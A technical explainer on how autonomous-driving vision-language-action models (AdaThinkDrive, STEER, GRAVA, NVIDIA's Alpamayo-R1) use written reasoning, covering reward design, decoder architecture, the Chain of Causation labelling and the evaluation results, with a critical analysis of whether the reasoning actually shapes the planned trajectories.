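In *AdaThinkDrive*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how the value of reasoning varies with scene difficulty. They sorted NAVSIM scenes by whether the car was near a road boundary and whether any object might affect its driving. Level 1 scenes met neither condition, Level 2 met one and Level 3 met both. With models of two sizes, reasoning lowered the score at Level 1 and raised it at Levels 2 and 3.

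The definition of the levels partly explains this result. The reasoning text covers road boundaries, traffic lights and important objects, so there is little to describe in a Level 1 scene. Reasoning can still introduce mistakes. In one simple scene, a model that reasoned in every scene treated an oncoming car 40 metres away as important, selected a lane change and planned a path that went outside the drivable area.

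AutoVLA's reward penalizes long reasoning in every scene, while AdaThinkDrive's favours reasoning or skipping it, depending on the scene. Each scene starts with a label, "simple" for Level 1 and "challenging" for the other levels, and outputs in the matching mode earn an extra point. The label flips during training if the other mode is more common among the sampled outputs, scores higher on average and has an average PDMS above 0.9. The trained model reasoned in 96% of challenging scenes and skipped reasoning in 84% of simple ones.

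*STEER* (2026) drops the difficulty labels. Its developers, who include researchers at Li Auto, argue that plain GRPO can't distinguish a bad choice of mode from a badly executed path because it gives every token in an output the same advantage. When the model is unsure which mode to use, STEER forces it to try both. The token that selects the mode then receives an extra advantage equal to the output's reward minus the average reward of the other mode. With PDMS as the reward, output B in the crosswalk example would receive 0.50 − 0.85 = −0.35. This is a clear signal against fast mode, whereas plain GRPO gave almost none. The full method chose the better-scoring mode in 81.1% of scenes, compared with 69.3% for plain GRPO.

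The table gives the PDMS of both systems when they never reason, always reason or choose for themselves.

| System and training stage | Never | Always | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaThinkDrive, fine-tuned | 83.3 | 86.2 | n/a |
| AdaThinkDrive, after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 88.9 | 90.3 |
| STEER, fine-tuned | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| STEER, after reinforcement learning | 89.9 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

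In AdaThinkDrive, reinforcement learning shrank the advantage of always reasoning over never reasoning from 2.9 points to 0.6. The model could apparently learn from rewards much of what reasoning had added. The further gain from choosing when to reason is harder to interpret, because the "never" and "always" models appear to lack the adaptive model's pretraining on driving questions. In a cleaner ablation, removing only the reward for choosing the right mode lowered the score from 90.3 to 89.1. The adaptive model also beat the never-reasoning model by 2.2 points in Level 1 scenes, where it seldom reasoned, so much of its advantage there probably came from training.

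STEER's comparison is more direct because it forces one trained network into each mode. Always reasoning gained 0.9 points over never reasoning and increased the time per scene from 2.4 to 6.7 seconds. Letting the network choose when to reason gained another 0.4 points and took 5.1 seconds. By the end of training, STEER reasoned in 64% of scenes, far more than the estimate for AutoVLA. How often a model reasons therefore seems to depend on how its developers set up the reward as well as on the scenes. Reasoning text is not necessary for a score at this level, since DiffusionDriveV2, a planner that writes no text but uses lidar as well as cameras, also scored 91.2.

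### GRAVA: reasoning tied to objects in the image

A sentence such as "slow down for the stopped car" doesn't identify which car it refers to. In *GRAVA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label each object that matters to its decision with a bounding box (a rectangle in the camera image) and a physical state, such as distance and speed. In one example, a car has stopped 15 metres ahead in the same lane and another car is in the lane to the right. The model's text gives the first car's box, its distance and the fact that it is stationary, followed by the conclusion that the ego vehicle should slow down and follow. The second car is a reason for caution on that side. The combined decision is to stay in the lane and decelerate.

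The training examples are again rationalizations, because the annotation system starts from the recorded path and works back to objects that could explain it. But a box and a distance are easier to check than a general remark, because a separate object detector could test whether there is a stationary car at that spot.

After reasoning, GRAVA outputs one of four types of motion (stop, crawl, curve or cruise) and a few parameters. In the crosswalk scene, it might output "stop" with an endpoint 24 metres ahead. A formula with no learned weights then expands this into eight waypoints over four seconds.

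Liu and colleagues also use a form of GRPO. If all the sampled outputs for a scene earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that scene. They therefore select scenes where the model sometimes drives well and sometimes badly. In one round, 4,676 of 102,861 candidate scenes qualified.

The full model scored 90.5 on NAVSIM. Writing waypoints directly instead of choosing a motion type lowered the score to 87.2, and leaving out the pretraining on questions about grounded objects lowered it to 79.8. Before reinforcement learning, the score was 82.1. All these versions wrote the full reasoning, so the NAVSIM results don't show what the reasoning contributes. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning only on an internal benchmark of blocked routes, lane borrowing and road hazards. The benchmark's driving score is zero if the car collides or leaves the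 drivable area, and otherwise combines correct responses to key objects, progress and comfort.

| Version of GRAVA | Driving score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 74.8 |
| Coarse reasoning | 77.9 |
| Grounded objects only | 85.5 |
| Full reasoning | 90.1 |
| Full reasoning, ungrounded pretraining | 82.2 |
| Full reasoning, no pretraining | 79.7 |
| Full reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 73.1 |

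Coarse reasoning added 3.1 points and full reasoning 15.3, so the specific content of the reasoning seems to matter. The 15.3-point gain is far larger than the differences of under one point for AdaThinkDrive and STEER on NAVSIM after reinforcement learning. These scenes often require deciding whether to pass or wait for a particular object, which is where grounded reasoning should help most. The metric also favours grounded reasoning, because responses to key objects make up 45% of the weighted part of the score. Other groups can't repeat the comparison without access to the benchmark.

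Liu and colleagues also tested whether GRAVA's path depends on its text. For the same scene, they replaced reasoning that had led to a poor result with reasoning that had led to a good one, and the average PDMS rose from 0.438 to 0.823 on a 0-to-1 scale. The text therefore appears to influence the path, but they report no control that changed the wording but not the meaning. The better reasoning also ended with its own driving decision, so the improvement could have come from that decision alone rather than from the boxes and distances before it.

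## Alpamayo: how a stated cause conditions the trajectory decoder

EMMA and AutoVLA each use one network to write both the reasons and the path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 divides the work between a language model, which writes a short reason, and a smaller action decoder, which reads the language model's stored vectors and computes the path. *Alpamayo-R1* states that driving decisions in the reasoning "should directly condition or control low-level trajectory generation". This requires the decoder to have access to the reasoning, which the architecture provides, and the reasoning to contain useful information about the path. NVIDIA built a new dataset, Chain of Causation, to meet the second requirement.

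Alpamayo-R1 became Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, after its publication (NVIDIA, *LLM Info*, 2026). The public version has about 10 billion parameters, 8 billion in the language model and 2 billion in the decoder. Its successors, described in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) and *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), also combine a language model with a decoder. In Alpamayo 2 Super, the language model has grown to 32 billion parameters, but the decoder only to 2.3 billion.

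### One sequence in four parts

Alpamayo-R1 treats driving as the prediction of a single sequence:

[images, motion history, reasoning, trajectory]

Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the images and motion history come before the reasoning. Changing one word of the reasoning therefore leaves the stored vectors for the images and motion history unchanged and alters only those from that word onward.

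The public model normally takes four frames from each of four cameras, or 16 images covering 0.4 seconds. The deployment guide, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)*, allows up to 192 tokens per image, or 3,072 for all 16. The guide's sample input also includes a motion history of 16 past positions. The gaps between successive positions shrink from 95 cm to 87 cm, which indicates that the car is slowing gently.

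All this goes into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA developed for robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. Its training included 3.7 million questions and answers about images and videos. About 24,700 of them concerned driving videos, and some included reasoning that the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated about the next action. NVIDIA then trained Cosmos-Reason on another 100,000 driving samples, which mark the critical objects and explain the next action, before training it to output a path.

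### Acceleration and curvature instead of positions

EMMA writes its path as positions. NVIDIA first tried training on positions too, but noise in the recorded positions often made training less stable. Alpamayo-R1 instead predicts two control values for each tenth of a second, an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ*. Curvature is the inverse of the turning radius, so 0.01 per metre corresponds to a 100-metre radius. Software produces the training targets by fitting a smooth series of these values to each recorded drive.

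A simple model of vehicle motion, called the unicycle model, converts the controls back into positions. It treats the car as a point with a position (x, y), a heading θ and a speed v, which always moves in the direction it faces. For a time step Δt, the new values, marked with a prime, are

v′ = v + Δt · a

θ′ = θ + Δt · κ · v + ½ · Δt² · κ · a

x′ = x + ½ · Δt · (v cos θ + v′ cos θ′)

y′ = y + ½ · Δt · (v sin θ + v′ sin θ′)

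Suppose the car starts at position (0, 0) with a heading of zero and a speed of 10 m/s. The decoder outputs an acceleration of −2 m/s² and a curvature of 0.01 per metre, and the time step is 0.1 s.

1. The new speed is 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 9.8 m/s.
2. The new heading is 0.1 × 0.01 × 10 + ½ × 0.01 × 0.01 × (−2) = 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099 radians, or about 0.57 degrees.
3. The car moves forward by ½ × 0.1 × (10 × cos 0 + 9.8 × cos 0.0099) = 0.990 m.
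4. It moves sideways by ½ × 0.1 × (10 × sin 0 + 9.8 × sin 0.0099) = 0.0049 m, or about half a centimetre.

The next step starts from these values. A full plan has 64 steps and covers 6.4 seconds, which the original paper rounds to six. The gentle stop in the crosswalk scene would have zero curvature throughout and an acceleration of −2 m/s² for the first 50 steps. The last 14 accelerations must be zero, because under these equations further braking would make the stopped car roll backward.

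This format rules out the sudden sideways jump that EMMA's text allows, since the car can only move along its heading. But it still allows plans that the car can't drive. The sideways acceleration in a bend is v² × κ, which is a comfortable 1 m/s² in the worked example. At the same speed, a curvature of 0.1 per metre would require 10 m/s², roughly the limit of ordinary tyres' grip on a dry road. The decoder has to learn from recorded drives to avoid such values.

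### Training on tokens that the car never generates

A plan contains 128 numbers, two for each of 64 steps. For training, the range of possible values is divided into many equal intervals, each with its own special token, and each number is replaced by the token for its interval. The language model learns to predict these 128 tokens after the reasoning text, the same way it learns to predict words.

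On the road, the language model stops after the reasoning, and the separate decoder produces the plan as continuous values. The paper's account of the method specifies that the model does not use the discrete tokens when driving, and the deployment guide lists the language model's stored vectors as the decoder's input. A caption in the paper suggests otherwise, describing the decoder as converting those tokens into waypoints.

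Speed is the clearest reason for the second decoder. On the workstation graphics card NVIDIA used for its timings, generating the trajectory as tokens took 222 milliseconds, while the continuous decoder took 8.75. A car moving at 10 m/s travels 2.2 metres while the tokens are generated, but only 9 centimetres while the continuous decoder runs. Token generation is slower because the model must produce the tokens one after another, whereas the decoder refines all 64 trajectory steps at once.

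NVIDIA keeps the tokens in training because they put words and motion in the same sequence. The language model can then learn which motions go with which explanations from a single training objective. The tokens also make reinforcement learning easier, because the model assigns each one an explicit probability.

The paper compares the continuous decoder with a model of the same size that generates trajectories as tokens. The comparison uses the smallest average displacement error (ADE) among six sampled trajectories, measured over six seconds.

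| Decoder | Error | Plans with comfortable acceleration | Relative decoding speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.681 m | 44.05% | 1.00 |
| Continuous | 0.644 m | 97.38% | 1.16 |

The models differ much more in comfort than in accuracy. Small errors from step to step can make the ride jerky but hardly change where the car ends up. The token model used six tokens from a learned compression scheme rather than 128 tokens for acceleration and curvature, so the benefit could come from the control values, the continuous decoder or both. Using only six tokens also explains why the continuous decoder's speed advantage in this table is so small.

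### How the decoder reads the reasoning

The link between the two networks is the key-value cache, which language models already use to save work. In each layer of the model, every token has a vector called a key and another called a value. To compute the vector at a new position, the model forms a third vector, the query, and compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far. Each comparison gives a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The result is the weighted sum of the values:

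output = w₁ · value₁ + w₂ · value₂ + … + wₙ · valueₙ

A token's keys and values don't change once computed, so the model caches them instead of reprocessing 16 images for every new word.

The decoder is built like the language model, with the same number of attention heads (parallel copies of the comparison just described) and the same attention dimensions. This lets it compare its own queries with the language model's keys and take weighted sums of the language model's values. The decoder is narrower elsewhere to save time.

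A simplified example shows how much the influence of the words can vary. Suppose the cache has only three entries and each value is a single number, with negative values pushing the plan toward braking. The word "yield" has a value of −3, the image patch showing the pedestrian −2, and the motion history 0. If the decoder's attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the output is −1.5 − 0.6 + 0 = −2.1. Replacing "yield" with a word whose value is 0, while keeping the weights fixed, changes the output to −0.6. With weights of 0.02, 0.70 and 0.28, the same replacement changes it only from −1.46 to −1.40. Both decoders have full access to the reasoning, but only the first depends on it much. The design of Alpamayo-R1 doesn't determine which kind of decoder training will produce.

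Even large attention weights on the reasoning wouldn't show whether its meaning affects the trajectory. The language model attends to the images when it computes the entry for the word "pedestrian", so that entry can also carry the pedestrian's position or speed. A decoder might use the entry as a summary of the scene and depend very little on the word itself.

### From random noise to a plan

The decoder produces its plan by flow matching. It starts with random numbers in place of the 64 accelerations and curvatures and moves them toward a realistic plan in several small steps. To train it, NVIDIA mixes recorded plans with noise. If A is the recorded plan and ε is a set of random numbers of the same size, the mixture at stage t is

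Aₜ = t · A + (1 − t) · ε

Here t is the stage of the process, not time on the road. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded plan. The straight line from one to the other has the direction

target = A − ε

The decoder receives the mixture Aₜ, the stage t and the cache, and training brings its output closer to this target. For example, if one number in the plan is a recorded acceleration of −2 and its noise value is +1, the mixture at t = 0.3 is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.1, and the target is −2 − 1 = −3.

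On the road there is no recorded plan, so the decoder has to estimate the direction. If F is its estimate and δ is the step size, each update is

Aₜ₊δ = Aₜ + δ · F(Aₜ, scene, reasoning)

This is called an Euler step. The default step size is 0.1, which gives ten steps, though NVIDIA used five for the timings and the comparison above. If the estimate were always −3, the value in the example would go from 1 to 0.7, then to 0.4, and would reach −2 on the tenth step.

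The reasoning enters through F. With the usual squared-error loss, the best estimate is the average of all the targets consistent with the current mixture and the cache. In the earlier crosswalk scene, the imaginary model A braked with probability 0.95 after "yield" and 0.10 after "road is clear", while model B braked with probability 0.865 after either. In this example, braking means an acceleration of −2, not braking means 0, and the noise value is again +1.

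| Decoder and sentence | Average acceleration | First estimate F | Value after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like model A, "yield" | −1.90 | −2.90 | 0.71 |
| Like model A, "road is clear" | −0.20 | −1.20 | 0.88 |
| Like model B, either sentence | −1.73 | −2.73 | 0.73 |

For a decoder like model A, the two sentences lead to different values from the first step. The decoder reads the cache again at every step, so the difference can keep growing. In later steps, the mixture also indicates where the plan is heading, so the estimate moves from the average toward one of the two outcomes. Depending on the starting noise, the decoder can therefore produce a plan that brakes or one that doesn't, rather than an average that brakes half as hard and still reaches the pedestrian.

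Within a single plan, the language model finishes the stated reason before the first denoising step, and the decoder cannot send anything back to it. The text therefore stays the same even if the stated decision turns out to be hard to carry out.

### Keeping the decoder's errors out of the language model

Neural networks learn by tracing an error backward through the computation and adjusting each weight that contributed to it. Because the decoder starts from the language model's cache, its errors would normally adjust the language model's weights too. NVIDIA prevents this with a stop-gradient. The decoder still receives the cached vectors, but the backward pass treats them as fixed numbers, so only the decoder's weights change.

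NVIDIA adapted this arrangement from a robotics model whose developers call it knowledge insulation. It protects what the language model has already learned from a training signal unrelated to language. But it also means that the language model in Alpamayo-R1 cannot learn from the decoder's errors which reasons would have led to a better path, although the decoder can still learn to use the reasoning.

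The 128 unused tokens therefore matter, because they are the language model's main direct training signal for what the car should do. They come after the reasoning, so learning to predict them encourages the model to store information about the path in the vectors for earlier positions, including those of the reasoning text. The decoder later reads the same vectors. However, nothing in this arrangement forces the tokens and the decoder to agree, so the decoder could produce a different trajectory even if the tokens match the reasoning perfectly.

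### Three faults in earlier reasoning data

Reasoning does little to help a decoder predict the path if the training examples contain reasons unrelated to that path. NVIDIA found three common faults in earlier driving datasets.

Some labels were vague about what the car should do. One described a person pushing a trolley toward the car and ended "Please be cautious", which could mean braking, steering away or continuing at the same speed. Others gave superficial reasons, such as sunny weather or a wide road, that would have been equally true if the driver had done something else.

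The third fault, which NVIDIA calls causal confusion, is harder to spot. Annotators often watched the whole video before writing, so they could cite events that happened after the moment when the model has to decide. In the crosswalk scene, such a label might attribute the braking to a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked van at that moment. A model trained on that example learns to write about a pedestrian it cannot detect, and may later do so when no pedestrian is there.

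### A fixed list of decisions

Every explanation in the Chain of Causation dataset starts from a decision on a fixed list. There are seven decisions about speed, such as following the vehicle ahead, yielding or accelerating to overtake. Another eight concern steering, including lane keeping, lane changes, turns and a "nudge", a small sideways move to leave more room for an obstacle. Annotators choose at most one of each kind, and none if the driver's behaviour doesn't change.

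The speed decisions distinguish more than how the car moves. The same gentle braking can have four different labels.

| What the driver is slowing for | Decision |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian stepping onto a crosswalk | Yield |
| A slower car ahead in the same lane | Lead obstacle following |
| A sharp bend or speed bump | Speed adaptation |
| A red light with no car in front | Stop for static constraints |

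So the decision already contains part of the cause. Different causes can require the decoder to produce different motion later in the plan. A car yielding to a pedestrian can move off once the crossing is clear, while one at a red light has to wait for the signal.

The set of causes is open-ended. Annotators can record road users, traffic lights, signs, road shape, lane markings, the route and conditions such as poor visibility, but only if they influenced the decision. They must also prefer the immediate cause. For example, if the car is second in a queue at a red light, the cause is the stopped car in front, not the light.

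The final label joins decision and cause in a sentence or two. For the crosswalk scene, it might be "Yield to the pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk ahead". Trained models generate text in much the same style. In a sample NVIDIA published for developers, Alpamayo 1 generates "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones" as the car approaches a construction zone.

### Separating the past from the future

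To prevent causal confusion, NVIDIA splits the video in each example at a chosen moment, called the keyframe. The two seconds before it are the history, and the six seconds after it are the future. Causes may come only from the history.

For most sudden events, the keyframe is about 0.5 seconds before the driver starts the manoeuvre. If a driver begins braking for a pedestrian 9.0 seconds into a 20-second clip, the keyframe is at 8.5 seconds, the history runs from 6.5 to 8.5 and the future from 8.5 to 14.5. People usually take longer than half a second to notice a hazard and press the brake, so the pedestrian should already be visible at the keyframe. If a traffic light turns yellow or red less than half a second before the car begins to slow, the keyframe moves to the frame where the light changes, because the change would otherwise fall in the future window.

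Some decisions build up gradually, as when a driver who needs to change lanes may have to wait for a gap. For these, annotators mark a range of time and software samples keyframes from it. The dataset also includes cases in which a pedestrian wants to cross but the car rightly keeps going. Without these cases, a model could learn to brake whenever a pedestrian is mentioned.

Human annotators work in two stages. They first view only the history and list the possible causes. Then they watch the future, discard examples of illegal or unsafe driving, identify the driver's first decision and write an explanation using only causes from the first stage. If none of these explains the decision, they mark the cause as unobserved. A second person checks every label, and experienced auditors review 10% to 20% of them.

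People write or verify only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, software marks keyframes where the meta-action changes, such as from "maintain speed" to "gentle decelerate". A large model such as GPT-5 then receives the video at two frames per second, along with the car's trajectory and meta-actions. It is instructed to take causes from the first two seconds and use the next six to identify the decision. This is a weaker safeguard than the one for human annotators, who commit to a list of causes before they see what happens next.

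The paper describes 700,000 labelled video segments. NVIDIA now reports 3 million reasoning labels for Alpamayo 1 and about 3.7 million for Alpamayo 2 Super. Most of these labels are private. The public portion has 2,077 human-verified labels, so outsiders can judge the style but not the accuracy of the automatic labels that make up most of the training data. NVIDIA has also released its labelling software, so other groups can run the procedure on their own recordings.

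### What the future still contributes

The division at the keyframe applies only to causes. Annotators deliberately identify the decision from what the driver did after the keyframe, because the past often leaves several reasonable options open. If a delivery van blocks half the lane, a driver might wait behind it or steer around it, and two seconds of history may not show which.

As a result, the labelled text contains information about the path that the images lack. The decoder's training objective uses this text, so the decoder can reduce its error by following a phrase such as "nudge to the left" when the scene alone is ambiguous. This is a good reason to expect the path to depend on the reasoning, and a stronger one than the presence of the words in the cache. On the road, however, the language model must make the decision without information about the future, and a decoder that has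 learned to rely on the text may follow a wrong choice.

The public model's short camera history may also bring back some of the causal confusion. Annotators can cite anything visible in the last two seconds, but the model's frames cover only 0.4 seconds. An annotator could legitimately cite a cyclist who disappeared behind a lorry one second before the keyframe, but the cyclist would appear in none of the model's images.

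Despite their name, the labels do not establish causation. They are still rationalizations in Kim and colleagues' sense, since nobody asked the driver or tested whether the driver would have acted differently without the stated cause. A driver who slowed near a crosswalk may have been responding to a pedestrian, a red light beyond it or both. The problem is clearest in the newest labelling method, in which Alpamayo 2 Super by default writes labels with access to the recorded future path. When a clip has no recorded future, NVIDIA suggests having the model predict a path and passing that prediction to the labeller as if it were the driver's actual motion, so the resulting text explains a path that no driver took.

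### How NVIDIA graded the labels

NVIDIA assembled 2,000 samples for evaluating labels and used GPT-5 as the judge. To make invented answers less likely, the team broke the grading into true-or-false questions about whether the label gave the right decision, whether it included the causes and whether the causes explained the decision. GPT-5 agreed with human graders 92% of the time on the same set of automatic labels.

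On this test, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for causal relationships than free-form reasoning did, or about 2.3 times as high. The paper doesn't give the two scores, so the improvement could be from 10% to 23% or from 40% to 93%, which would describe datasets of very different quality. The comparison also somewhat favours the structured labels, because their format requires an explicit decision and a cause, which are among the things the test checks.

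The 92% agreement makes the judge more credible but doesn't rule out shared mistakes. If humans marked 90% of the statements true, a judge that always answered "true" would agree with them 90% of the time, and the paper doesn't report what share they marked true. GPT-5 is also one of the models NVIDIA names for writing the automatic labels, so it may tend to accept explanations like those it would write, such as one that cites a plausible pedestrian when the driver actually slowed for a light.

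Both figures come from GPT-5 and human graders judging labels for recorded manoeuvres, so they don't measure how well a model trained on those labels drives. Such a model could write equally sound reasons and still choose a poor path, or drive well while its decoder ignored the text. NVIDIA found that fine-tuning on these labels did not reliably make the text and the trajectory agree, and it added a reward for consistency in a later stage of reinforcement learning.

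## Alpamayo in training, simulation and on the road

In NVIDIA's own check, Alpamayo-R1's reasons matched its paths in only 62% of cases after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the Chain of Causation labels. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, imitation can also lead the model to copy errors from the automatic labels, memorize common explanations, or cite objects that aren't in the scene.

NVIDIA therefore added a round of reinforcement learning with GRPO, without the division by the standard deviation that stalled training in the NoRD experiments. Because this stage takes a lot of compute, NVIDIA concentrated on scenes where the model's output probabilities conflicted with the rewards, for instance where a low-scoring output had a high probability. It added a similar number of random scenes to keep the training data varied.

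### Three rewards

The first reward is a score from 0 to 5 that a large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Cosmos-Reason, gives to the reasoning text. This critic receives the camera images from the last moment before the decision, the label for that scene and the text Alpamayo-R1 generated. A 5 means both the behaviour and the causes match the label. A 3 means the behaviour is roughly right but the reasons are incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 1 means the behaviour is wrong.

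NVIDIA argues for using a critic on the grounds that judging an explanation is easier than writing one, so a model that explains driving poorly may still recognize a good explanation. Giving the critic the label makes judging easier still, but it also means that the reward favours resemblance to the label over truth. If a driver slowed for both a pedestrian and a red light, and the annotator mentioned only the pedestrian, an explanation that cites the light will probably get a lower reward.

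The second reward is 1 if the reasoning agrees with the path and 0 if it doesn't. The third penalizes the path's squared distance from the recorded drive, collisions with obstacles, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch).

### Checking a path against its reason

The agreement check uses the same meta-actions as NVIDIA's labelling software. Suppose that in the crosswalk scene the model writes "Yield to the pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk ahead" and plans to brake at 2 m/s² in a straight line.

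1. Software labels each tenth of a second of the path. The first 50 labels for speed are "gentle decelerate" and the last 14 are "stop". All 64 labels for steering are "go straight".
2. A parser extracts the intended behaviour from the text. "Yield" implies slowing or stopping, and the text mentions no change of direction.
3. A set of rules compares the two. Speed and steering both match, so the reward is 1.

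The table applies the same check to other outputs for this scene. It assumes that braking at 2 m/s² counts as gentle.

| Reasoning text | Path | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yield to the pedestrian | Brakes in a straight line | 1 |
| Yield to the pedestrian | Continues at 10 m/s | 0 |
| Yield to the pedestrian | Brakes while steering left | 0 |
| Stop for the red light | Brakes in a straight line | 1 |
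| Keep lane and maintain speed, the road is clear | Continues at 10 m/s | 1 |
| Be cautious near the crosswalk | Brakes in a straight line | 0 |

The fourth output cites a light that doesn't exist, and the fifth plans a path that hits the pedestrian. Both pass because the check only compares the stated behaviour with the planned motion. Catching the false cause is left to the critic, and catching the collision to the trajectory reward. The last output fails because the parser can't find a decision in it, so some of the original 38% of failures may have been vague texts rather than contradictions.

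Agreement between the text and the path does not prove that the text determines the path, although NVIDIA describes this reward as ensuring that actions faithfully follow the reasoning. Model B from the earlier crosswalk example brakes 86.5% of the time whatever it writes. Because it writes "yield" 90% of the time, its text and path would still agree in about 79% of cases (0.9 × 0.865 + 0.1 × 0.135). Training can raise agreement by making the path follow the text, or by making the text better predict a path that the decoder would have chosen from the images anyway.

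### What each reward changed

NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model, adding them one at a time. All the figures come from the most likely of six sampled outputs.

| Training | Distance error (ADE) | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
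| Plus agreement reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding only the explanation text raised that text's grade by 45%, but the planned path moved slightly further from the recorded drive and agreed with the text less often than before. The model had learned to write better explanations without planning accordingly, so anyone who read only the explanations would have wrongly concluded that its driving had improved a lot.

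Adding the agreement reward reversed this. Agreement rose to 0.85, 37% above the starting point, and the distance error fell by 9%, even though neither of the rewards in use measured distance. This is some evidence that better reasons led to better paths. However, the path could improve without the decoder using the text, because the reasoning reward pushes the text toward what the human driver did and the agreement reward then favours any path that matches that text.

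Training directly rewarded the measures behind the two headline gains, 45% in reasoning quality and 37% in agreement, so the gains show that the optimization worked. A different critic might give the new texts lower scores, and editing the text might hardly change the path. Both figures also come from the version trained without the safety reward. With all three rewards, the gains were 42% and 34%, and about one output in six still failed the agreement check.

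Most of the drop in close encounters came from the safety reward, which NVIDIA used to penalize unsafe paths directly. The reasoning and agreement rewards together reduced the rate by 0.7 percentage points, and the safety reward reduced it by another 2.5.

### Open-loop results

In a separate experiment, NVIDIA compared models with and without reasoning before any reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned three versions on the same Chain of Causation clips. One learned only the path, another learned meta-actions and the path, and the third learned the written reasons and the path. The table gives the average error over six seconds for the best of six sampled paths, which is why the errors are less than half those in the previous table. A car has to commit to one path without knowing which of the six will turn out best.

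| Test scenes and model size | Path only | Meta-actions and path | Reasons and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no route given, 0.5 billion | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| Ordinary, no route given, 3 billion | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| Ordinary, route given, 0.5 billion | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Challenging, route given, 0.5 billion | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

The widely quoted 12% improvement comes from the last row, where adding reasons reduced the error by 12.6 cm. In ordinary scenes, the improvement over the path-only version ranged from 1.6% to 7%. For comparison, enlarging the language model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reduced the error by 11% in a separate test on ordinary driving. NVIDIA doesn't report error ranges or the number of challenging scenes it used, so the smallest differences may be noise.

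Meta-actions account for about half of the gain in challenging scenes, and replacing them with written reasons accounts for the other half. A label such as "gentle decelerate" doesn't include a reason, so the first half could come from choosing a coarse manoeuvre before a precise path, as seemed likely for EMMA's driving decisions. In the 3-billion-parameter model, meta-actions accounted for nearly three quarters of the gain, but in the small model without a route they slightly increased the error.

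All three versions trained on the same clips, so extra driving footage can't explain the difference, and neither can reinforcement learning. But the version with reasons had also learned from the labels, and it generated text during the test. NVIDIA didn't separate these two effects by testing a model that learned from the labels but planned without writing anything. EMMA's results suggest that such a model might have done about as well.

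### Seventy-five simulated scenes

For closed-loop tests, NVIDIA uses its own simulator, AlpaSim, which reconstructs recorded drives in three dimensions and renders new camera images when the car departs from the original path. The test used 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, chosen for dense traffic and difficult interactions. A simulation ended as soon as the car left the drivable area or came too close to another road user. NVIDIA excluded events more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the rendered images become unreliable there.

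The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reports these results against the path-only version.

| Measure | Path only | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Close encounters | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres per event | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| Kilometres per event, without rear-end encounters | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The original headline figures of 35% fewer off-road events and 25% fewer close encounters come from these rates. In absolute terms, the number of scenes with an off-road event fell from about 13 to 8, and the number with a close encounter fell from about 3 to 2.

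NVIDIA has since changed the claim. The abstract of the January 2026 revision of *Alpamayo-R1* applies the 35% reduction to close encounters and no longer mentions off-road events. *Training Cars to Reason*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise reports that close encounters fell from 17% to 11% in 75 scenes. The first version probably swapped the two labels. NVIDIA's catalogue page for Alpamayo 1.5 still repeats the old figures as if they described that model.

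The distances in the original table also suggest a swap. Leaving out rear-end encounters more than doubled the path-only model's distance per event, from 0.38 to 0.86 km, so over half of its events must have been rear-end encounters. That is possible if close encounters of every kind made up 17 of the 21 percentage points, but not if they made up only 4.

The same arithmetic makes the safety result look weaker. Without rear-end encounters, the share of scenes with an event falls only from roughly 9% to 8%, well within the uncertainty. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore in cases where another vehicle came too close from behind. The other vehicles in this test followed their recorded paths, so a car behind could not respond if the simulated car braked earlier or harder than the original driver did. NVIDIA describes this weakness of replayed traffic in its instructions for a later model.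 The reasoning model may therefore have avoided danger, or it may only have matched the original driver's speed more closely.

Like the open-loop experiment, this one compares fine-tuning with and without reasons, so it can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of writing reasons out. It is also limited to 75 scenes. If the ranges in the table reflect repeated runs of those same scenes, they don't show how much the result would change with different ones.

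### The road test and the 99 milliseconds

NVIDIA also put the model in a test vehicle, which drove through complex urban traffic without human intervention. In one example, the car slowed for a red light, waited, and turned when the light changed. The paper reports no distance, number of drives or comparison with the path-only model, so the test shows that the system can run in a car but not whether reasoning made the driving safer.

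The often-quoted latency of 99 ms was measured on a workstation graphics card, the RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell. Encoding the images took 3.4 ms, processing them and the other inputs took 16.5 ms, generating 40 tokens of reasoning took 70 ms, and decoding the path took 8.75 ms. The same model without reasoning needed 29 ms. A car moving at 10 m/s travels about 1 metre in 99 ms and 29 cm in 29 ms.

NVIDIA gives 100 ms as the typical limit for real-time driving. At 1.75 ms per token, a forty-first token would have exceeded it.

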